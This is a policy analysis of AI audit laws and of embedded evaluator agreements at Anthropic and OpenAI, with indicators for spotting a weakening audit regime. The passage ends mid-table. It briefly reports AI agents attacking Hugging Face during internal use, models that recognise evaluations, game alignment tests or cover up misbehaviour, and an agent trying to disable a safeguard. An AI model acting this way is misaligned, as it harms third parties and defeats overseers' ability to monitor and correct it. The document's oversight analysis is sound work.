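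A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations, and it must justify rejecting any of them. The European Commission can impose fines, but only after its own investigation. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation that began two years earlier. The Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before X's first audit was due, which shows that it can act without audits. That may give platforms a reason to take the law seriously even if their auditors are lenient. The case leaves open whether audits help the Commission find violations.

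### No settled idea of an AI audit

The accounting firms that audit platforms can borrow methods from financial auditing, but AI auditors have less to draw on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents about AI audits that cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. Such an audit might examine how a hospital's diagnostic software receives patient data and how doctors use its advice.

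About two-thirds of the documents proposed or outlined an audit rather than applying an existing method. Over half did not explicitly name an auditor role, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal. Davis and colleagues conclude that many of these "audits" are closer to evaluations.

These proportions do not describe AI auditing as a whole. The review left out audits that look only at a model, its searches ended in November 2024, and academic papers naturally contain many proposals. Companies may also commission audits that they never publish. Still, only a quarter of the documents in the review discussed involving outside vendors, although an AI system often combines parts from several companies. New York's auditors had already run into this problem because Local Law 144 places its duties on employers,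 while the vendors that lease them the tools usually hold the data and technical details that an auditor needs.

Without an agreed method, auditors can also disagree about results that look simple. The law defines the impact ratio by comparing each group with the most selected one, so the ratio should never exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54 percent of the audits, mostly because auditors had chosen a different comparison group. A change in the ratio from one year to the next could therefore result from a change in the tool or merely from a change of auditor.

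### Disputes about value and a disappearing record

The people involved disagree about what an audit is for. One hiring-software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that bias did not influence its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues consider the New York audits inadequate as tests of bias. Wright and colleagues are somewhat more positive because the law has created a market for auditors and made some previously unavailable information public. A careful employer could fairly complain that it pays for an audit with no passing mark and publishes a document that may be used against it in court, while the city does not contact a competitor that publishes nothing.

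Apart from the FTC's, these records cover a few years at most. Short records are useful for finding faults in a law's design, because companies can use a loophole from the first day. Such faults will probably persist until somebody changes the rules, as the FTC did for Facebook. Short records are much less useful for predicting what happens when experienced staff leave, auditors get to know their clients or politicians lose interest, because those changes can take a decade.

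Decay in New York may be hard to measure even if it happens. The city keeps no public archive of the audits, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. One report vanished from its website before the researchers had properly saved it, so they had to exclude it from their study.

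## What AI audit laws and laboratory agreements provide, and where they are exposed

For the most capable AI systems, the record is shorter still. Illinois has passed the first American law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, but the requirement does not start until 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI did not agree to let outside evaluators work inside their companies until the autumn of 2026. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the terms of the law and the agreements, such as who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and who can stop its work. What METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has published about Anthropic also shows how one evaluator behaves when it finds something unwelcome.

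### Illinois lets developers choose their auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in July 2026. Its audit duty covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Each must publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Each must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

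The company chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before Pritzker signed the bill, says that the fee must be the auditor's only financial interest in the company and cannot depend on the result. This prohibits a bonus for a clean report but does not remove the pressure that made Gujarat's pollution audits unreliable, where a plant could hire a more lenient firm the next year.

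The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but Davis and colleagues found that AI auditors mostly don't. Until somebody writes them, two competent auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the requirement.

The law is fairly strong on access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it redacted for publication. The company may set security and confidentiality rules. If the company and the auditor disagree about what is reasonably necessary, the auditor will be arguing with its own client.

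Lawyers describe the scope of the audit slightly differently. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say it covers the part of the Act on safety frameworks, while Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. On the narrower reading, the auditor would mostly check whether a company follows its own framework. PwC did something similar at Facebook and found the privacy controls effective during the period of the Cambridge Analytica leak. The Illinois list of required subjects reduces this weakness, but a company could still cover a subject with a vague promise that is easy to keep.

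The public will see only part of the audit's result. The audited company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the audited company must also publish a redacted report and send the audit to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

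Those two offices would have to act on a bad report. The auditor states whether the company substantially complied and makes recommendations, and breaking the Act can lead to civil penalties. The emergency management agency will also receive summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Act covers so few companies that the paperwork is unlikely to overwhelm the agency. But the agency will need people who can tell a thorough frontier AI audit from a superficial one, and it will compete with nearly every developer to hire them.

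It is less clear how Illinois will pay for this work. While the bill was still before the legislature, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that developers would have to file disclosure statements and pay fees. Fees from a few companies could fund a small expert team, but only if the state sets them high enough and spends the money on oversight.

The law also provides a source of information that the auditor does not control. Large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and covered employees can use the attorney general's hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

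### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that regulate auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups, which will write standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, private bodies that a state recognizes as qualified to assess AI systems or developers. AB 1405 creates a registry and bans anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 also sets requirements for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

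The Transparency Coalition, which took part in the hearings, describes standards and a registry, but no requirement that developers hire anyone. Neither California's earlier law on frontier developers nor New York's requires audits. So for now, a developer in California can choose whether to have an audit, and can settle payment, access and publication with the auditor by contract.

California is sensible to start with the auditors, since Illinois will soon need people who know how to do AI audits. But a registry doesn't ensure good audits unless someone checks them. Gujarat certified its pollution auditors, and they still reported false readings. If California registers auditors based on paperwork and never reviews their audits, registration may make weak audits look more credible.

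Virginia is at an earlier stage and does not yet require anyone to commission, conduct or read an audit. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license verification organizations and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### Europe's undefined "appropriate" access

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models directly, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, but they choose the evaluators themselves. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office, and they publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce a serious risk. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025,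 and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines took effect a year later.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for evaluators to get "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They add that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. A company could call its access appropriate whether it gives an evaluator a few days with a finished model or opens its training records.

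The code also lets a company skip outside evaluation if it looked early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This exemption is reasonable when few evaluators exist, but if developers hired away the best ones, more companies could truthfully report that they found nobody qualified and skip the evaluation.

### Promises and drafts in Washington

The United States has no federal audit requirement for frontier developers. Several companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions this pledge as background to the company's agreement with METR. A pledge to work with an evaluator lets the company choose the evaluator, the terms and the duration.

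Congress has proposals but has not agreed on a bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) described a draft that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this point was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories.

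A federal law could make the Illinois audit unnecessary by requiring a better one, or it could replace the Illinois requirement with something weaker. A weaker replacement would be open repeal rather than decay, but it could come before the first Illinois audit in 2028.

Whatever Congress chooses, the methods for assessing AI are still immature, and a law that forces companies to give assessors access can't supply tests that don't yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

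### Government institutes and the evaluators they rely on

Governments also test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both examine what advanced models can do, especially capabilities that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both began with voluntary agreements with companies and had no legal power to demand access.

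The British and American governments can quickly change the priorities of their AI institutes. In 2025 both removed the word "safety" from the institutes' names. The British institute shifted more toward security and crime, and the American one toward helping industry and protecting national security. Neither change needed a new law. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI, the American institute, was about to get a new director.

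The two institutes also differ in funding. In 2025, the British institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal year 2024. These figures are too old to show what either body can do in December 2026. Still, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates. That is about seven times what Congress had set aside for the American institute, though the commitments may cover several years of work.

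METR receives some of its funding from the British institute. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, according to its website. Its software for running tests is intended for at least one government unit, among other users (METR (2026)). Sharing expertise this way makes sense while it is scarce, but trouble at one nonprofit could weaken private and public oversight in several places at once.

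### Six outsiders in Anthropic's offices

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who has continuing access to an AI company, similar to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started to work this way. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside the largest banks.

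METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. According to Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

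That last right matters because without it, readers can't tell whether the most damaging findings were removed from a report. Anthropic also does not pay METR, which is funded by donations. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because a bank can't send its examiners home, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which partly address the worry about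 publication but not the one about revocation. The six could also grow too familiar with the people around them, as FDA's returning investigators may have done.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm, looks weaker on independence. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture will attack new models to find their flaws, assess their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and test Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic will fund this work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither exists yet. A month later it wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is much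 larger than METR and could survive losing the contract, but it would still lose a lot if it upset Anthropic.

### OpenAI's shorter pilot

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot OpenAI announced on November 16 appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out separate tasks for the pilot's four assessors.

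METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research, another evaluator, will investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right.

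Three of the agreements are specific enough to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, as Amodei pledged | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models undermine controls | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
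| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, so readers would at least know if OpenAI had denied it access to something important.

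A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks of losing control may arise during internal use, long before release. Its example was an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research said that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

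Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against rumor, but it may also keep a problem out of the published findings if employees' accounts are the only evidence of it. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, some violations were hard to find unless workers talked.

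OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, which may be necessary to fix a security hole before criminals read about it. But if a new model replaces the old one during the delay, readers will learn about a danger in a system the company no longer uses.

Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but should also say clearly that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with deeper access in early 2027, and if they do, the narrow start will look like ordinary caution.

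### Whether METR publishes unwelcome findings

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill might keep quiet about bad news. METR has written about Anthropic often enough to allow a first test of whether this happens. An Anthropic risk report published in August 2026 concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend.

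METR's review of that section, published on October 20, contains criticisms that a captured evaluator would have had little reason to make. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that are not public, METR also judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the published evidence suggested.

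The test has limits. The review came out five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so it probably reflects METR's earlier access more than the new arrangement. METR also agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to the company. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator believes a model is too dangerous and the company wants to release it right away.

METR was critical on other occasions too. Its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found the company's conclusion inadequately supported. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines discussed in the updated review (METR (2026)). In March, one METR employee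 spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from another organization did the same at OpenAI in October, and their results were also unfavorable to the company.

In November METR came closer to contradicting Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic may have been responding to METR or acting on a decision already under way, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

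### Growing redactions

METR can publish its conclusions more freely than its reasons. In March 2026, its review of another Anthropic report contained five redactions. METR would have worded the label on one of them slightly differently. But it thought that revealing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving public understanding of the risk (METR (2026)).

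By November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

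This is not clear evidence of decay. The March report was about sabotage by models, while the November report was about the speed of Anthropic's research, which is more useful to competitors. Anthropic also had a safety argument, since helping rivals go faster could increase the danger. But readers have to trust METR's judgment much more in the November report than in the March one, because they can tell how much METR withheld but not whether it drew the right conclusion from that material.

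Published reports may also come disproportionately from companies that expected to look acceptable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence than earlier projects had. But the pilot's terms let a company with something to hide leave without the public finding out, and METR said the pilot was not designed for robust accountability.

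### Few clients and scarce experts

A large accounting firm has hundreds of clients. If it had 200 of equal size and lost one because of an honest opinion, it would lose 0.5 percent of its fees, while an AI auditor with five equal clients would lose 20 percent. Auditors under the Illinois law will face this pressure to keep clients because so few companies are large enough for the law to cover. An auditor could add clients outside frontier AI, but auditing them would give it less practice with frontier models.

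Donations protect METR's income from this pressure, but developers can still withdraw its access. METR has worked with five developers on trial risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If one of them stopped cooperating, METR would lose access to a fifth of the developers it studies, and donations couldn't restore it. An evaluator might therefore soften a report even without a financial reason to. METR's October review is some evidence that METR hasn't done so.

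Auditees can also hire the people who check them. New FDA drug investigators take years to train too, but drug companies do not usually compete to hire everyone who finishes. AI developers want almost exactly the skills that evaluators need, and can pay for them. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 70 times what METR raised in six months. Goodfire declined, reportedly because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. This is only one reported approach, so it does not show how many evaluators leave for laboratories.

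OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which could reduce the problem of promised jobs that De Chiara and Schwarz modeled. But such limits can also put off good recruits, and other jobs open to AI evaluators pay unusually well.

METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. Six people at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that number. METR has also agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run and preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. It can use its new funding to hire, but a handful of departures would hurt it much more than they would hurt a developer with thousands of employees.

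### Yearly audits of fast-changing models

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of a task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the growth over *t* months is

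growth = 2^(t / 3.6)

At this rate, an auditor who returned after 12 months would find models that handle tasks about ten times as long (2^3.33). Public models could already do tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tests, so a year later they would handle tasks of up to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Time horizons would grow about twelvefold between December 2026 and the start of the Illinois duty in January 2028. During Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, they would slightly more than double.

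This calculation measures task length, not risk. A model that can work ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous, and its developer may have improved its safeguards in the meantime. The doubling time could also change. But the result suggests that an auditor can't assume last year's tests are still hard enough. A test built around a day's work can't show how a model behaves in the fourth week of a project, when it may have had many more chances to make a mistake or hide one.

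Some audit findings go out of date more slowly, such as whether a company follows its own rules, protects its models from theft and listens to employees who raise concerns, because these depend on people and procedures. The Illinois audit seems to concentrate on such matters, so a yearly audit may be enough for them. The state's quarterly summaries of internal risks would help between audits, although the company writes them.

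Tests can also become less reliable without models becoming more capable. Apollo Research warns that models sometimes recognize an evaluation, and a model that does may behave better than usual. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. If so, even under a strict law, honest auditors could produce pro forma audits because they lack the means to find the problem.

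### Whether AI can help the auditors

The same progress could make auditors much more productive. An evaluator has to write software, run thousands of tests and read long records of what models did. METR found in November that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks, so an evaluator with ten staff may now be able to build tests that once required a much larger team. METR has also released Hawk, a platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, which other organizations can use instead of building their own. Transluce, which offers a tool called Docent for analyzing how AI agents behave, will have only six weeks at OpenAI to review a large number of records from earlier training and testing. Software could save the most time on this kind of work.

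The two exercises against the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI each took one or two people three weeks, and both revealed new vulnerabilities. An audit regime may therefore need fewer people than meat inspection does, provided that they are highly skilled. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

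None of this yet measures how much more an auditor finds with AI help, and there are reasons to expect a smaller benefit than the tools' capabilities suggest. Developers have the same tools and often better ones, so an auditor that doubles its output is no closer to keeping up with a company that has doubled its own. Auditors also get these tools from the companies they audit. METR relies on free use of companies' models, which a company could withdraw. An auditor who uses a developer's model to search for that model's misconduct also has to consider whether the model would report everything it found, since METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehavior. Using a rival company's model would reduce that risk, but the auditor would need permission to show it the developer's confidential records.

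## Warning signs that an AI audit regime is weakening

Warning signs for AI audits have to come mostly from older oversight regimes. Completed audits are the easiest thing to count, but an overseer can complete every audit while finding and fixing fewer problems each year. American hospital inspection shows how a scorecard can miss this decline.

Most US hospitals qualify for Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, by passing a private accreditor's survey. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began scoring the accreditors in 2009. For example, it checked whether their letters to hospitals contained the required information and whether their survey schedules were accurate. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), the accreditors' quarterly averages on five such measures ranged from 85 to 99 percent between 2017 and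 2019. CMS then retired the measures because the scores were so high. It also recognized that the measures were "administrative in nature" and did not assess how well accreditors judged hospitals.

CMS had a better measure, because state inspectors repeated a sample of the accreditors' surveys within 60 days. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, cited CMS disparity rates of 46 percent for hospitals and 57 percent for psychiatric hospitals. These rates reflect serious problems that the accreditors missed and the state inspectors found. Some of the disparity may be due to changes at the hospitals between the two surveys, but good paperwork evidently didn't guarantee a thorough survey.

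### Indicators to track

The table lists 13 indicators, roughly in the order in which they are likely to change.

| Indicator | How to compute it | Case that supports it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit price against cost | Fee ÷ independent estimate of the cost of a full audit | Gujarat plants paid 24,000 rupees on average for pollution audits, while a proper one cost around 40,000 | Software has made audits cheaper |
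| Senior technical staff | Vacant senior posts ÷ all senior posts; senior departures in a year ÷ senior staff at its start | Savings and loans took more risks after most of their supervisors resigned in 1983 | Trained successors were ready |
| Exemptions, extensions and reduced scope | Audits with any of these ÷ audits due | Exempt days canceled the penalties for absent nurses in Udaipur | Someone had documented a lower risk beforehand |
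| Years with the same team | Consecutive years in which the same team audits one auditee | Recalls were more likely after an FDA investigator returned to a device plant | A complex auditee takes years to understand |
| Results near the passing mark | Share of results just inside the limit, compared with the share in back-checks | 73% of Gujarat auditors' particle readings were just inside the limit, against 19% in back-checks | Auditees aimed for the limit and met it |
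| Gap between audits and back-checks | Serious problems that only the back-check found ÷ all serious problems it found | Gujarat auditors put 7% of plants over the particle limit, while back-checks put 59% over it | Conditions changed between the visits |
| Findings with consequences | Findings with a verified fix or a sanction within six months ÷ findings at least six months old | FDA did not return within six months for 91% of serious food-plant violations | The remaining problems take longer to fix |
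| Oldest open finding | Today's date − date of the oldest unresolved finding, alongside the median age | Contested mine-safety cases that ended in 2009 had taken 587 days on average | One unusual case is in court |
| Redactions and delay | Findings withheld ÷ all findings; days from delivery to publication | Inspectors general's reports took twice as long as usual to appear in late 2025 | The subject is more sensitive, or a security hole needs fixing first |
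| Internal use before audit | Date of the audit report − date staff first used the model | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face well before an audit of the finished model could have helped | Early use was a small, contained test |
| Checks completed on time | Checks completed by the deadline ÷ checks due, including overdue ones | On-time audits of English local bodies fell from 97% to 9% in five years | A temporary shock, after which the old rate returns |
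| Audits without a conclusion | Disclaimed opinions ÷ audits due | Backstop dates led to disclaimed opinions for 41% of English local bodies in 2024/25 | A one-time clearance of old audits |
| Serious harm after a clean audit | Number of incidents that a recent audit should have caught | PwC approved Facebook's privacy controls for the period of the Cambridge Analytica leak | The problem began later or was outside the audit's scope |

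English schools provide further evidence for tracking exemptions. In 2012 the government exempted schools with the top grade, "outstanding", from routine inspection. The exemption ended in 2020. *A return to inspection* (2022), by the school inspectorate Ofsted, reports that inspectors fully regraded 371 of these schools in 2021/22, on average more than 13 years after their last inspection. Only 17 percent kept the top grade, and 21 percent fell into the two lowest grades. Between inspections, Ofsted had assessed the schools' risk many times using exam results, complaints and other data, but had not found enough concern to inspect them. In 2021/22, the share of all schools with one of the top two grades rose to 88 percent, according to Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2022*.

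The 17 percent probably overstates how much exempt schools declined, because Ofsted started with those that had waited longest and had changed its standards since their last visit. Whittaker reported in *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* that 40 percent of the schools inspected in a later year kept the top grade. Still, the risk data had missed many schools that needed a new grade. If an AI regulator exempts developers for good risk scores, it should still fully audit a few of them, chosen at random.

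The evidence for measuring the time between internal use and an audit is much thinner, since it comes from one incident rather than from a regime that weakened. It is still worth measuring, because an audit can't prevent harm that has already happened. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A regulator that adopted this could also publish the share of models in use that have a valid finding.

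An overseer's loss of audience is harder to measure with a ratio. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* records that its senior staff testified to Congress 46 times that year, down from 60 the year before and short of a target of 90. But GAO attributes the shortfall partly to committees holding fewer hearings, and legislators and witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings. The number of appearances alone would therefore exaggerate how much less Congress was listening to GAO.

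### Early and late signs

Exemptions, staff departures and falling audit fees are early signs because they make poor audits more likely before late signs appear, such as missed deadlines, disclaimed opinions and accidents. In England, fees fell and experienced auditors left before most council audits were late, and many audits ended in disclaimed opinions several years after that. At the savings and loans, risky investment rose over the two years after the supervisors resigned, and the cost of the resulting failures came later. Both are known failures, so they don't show how often staff leave an overseer without lasting damage.

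Research on financial audits gives some support to watching auditors' staff. Christensen et al. (2016) asked auditors and investors what determines audit quality. Both groups thought the auditors' own characteristics might matter most, but that the most readily available sign of a bad audit was a restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts after investors have already relied on the wrong figures. The study collected opinions and did not test which signs predict failure.

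The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, found that job tenure correlated with audit quality, according to CFO Brew's *Is the accounting shortage behind the drop in audit quality* (2024). The firms where the most respondents had started their careers had the lowest deficiency rates. But the comparison covered only six firms, and good management may explain both the longer tenure and the better audits.

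Near misses can provide a warning after the early signs appear but before an accident happens. Jodi Goodall, who works on organizational reliability at the consultancy Brady Heywood, told ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, that the controls that fail in near misses are the same ones that fail in disasters. At an AI company, a near miss might be an agent trying to disable a safeguard before a monitor stops it. Goodall warned that organizations stop sharing such events if regulators punish them for doing so. A drop in reported near misses could therefore mean that safety has improved or that companies are reporting less.

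AI tests can also wear out while the audit regime keeps all its staff and powers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay, suggests watching for four signs:

- scores suddenly reach the top of a test's scale;
- the best systems' scores bunch together;
- scores improve but results in real use do not;
- test material turns up in training data.

METR found that the first sign has already appeared in most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. None of the four signs proves that a test has failed, since several models could reach the top of a safety test because they are all safer. Comparing the scores with incidents in real use would help distinguish a failed test from safer models.

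### Three years of decline with perfect completion

In a hypothetical state that requires 40 AI audits a year, the area each audit should cover contains two serious problems, or 80 in all.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits due | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Audits completed on time | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Completion rate** | **100%** | **100%** | **100%** |
| Audits with partial exemptions (reduced scope) | 4 | 10 | 20 |
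| Senior auditors | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Audits per senior auditor | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Serious problems found | 56 | 41 | 30 |
| Problems fixed within six months | 42 | 24 | 12 |
| Share of found problems fixed | 75% | 59% | 40% |
| **Share of all 80 problems fixed** | **53%** | **30%** | **15%** |

A full audit finds an average of 1.5 problems in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 1.0 in the third, because fewer experienced people are doing the work. A reduced audit finds 0.5 throughout. The number found in the third year is therefore

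(20 × 1.0) + (20 × 0.5) = 30

The number of problems fixed has fallen by 71 percent, even though the regulator has completed every audit on time for three years. The completion rate doesn't reflect this decline because it counts a reduced audit the same as a full one and doesn't measure what happens afterward. The regulator could truthfully announce its completion rate and a 46 percent fall in serious findings, and both would sound like good news.

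The exemptions alone would have lowered the number of fixes from 42 to 30. The loss of senior staff lowered it to about 22, and slower follow-up lowered it to 12. A legislator could have noticed the trouble in the second year, when the share of reduced audits rose from 10 to 25 percent and a quarter of the senior auditors had left.

In practice, nobody would know that there were 80 problems, but back-checks could provide an estimate. Each year, an independent team could repeat ten randomly chosen audits at full scope. If it found all 20 problems in them, it would see that the original auditors had reported about 14 of the 20 in the first year and seven or eight in the third. If the exempted developers really were safer, the team would also find few problems when it repeated those developers' audits.

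### How people could game the indicators

Once a number affects someone's budget or reputation, that person has a reason to improve the number without improving the work. This is often called Goodhart's law. Each indicator needs a publisher who would not benefit from hiding the problem, or a second source that can check it:

| Indicator | How someone could game it | Who should publish it |
|---|---|---|
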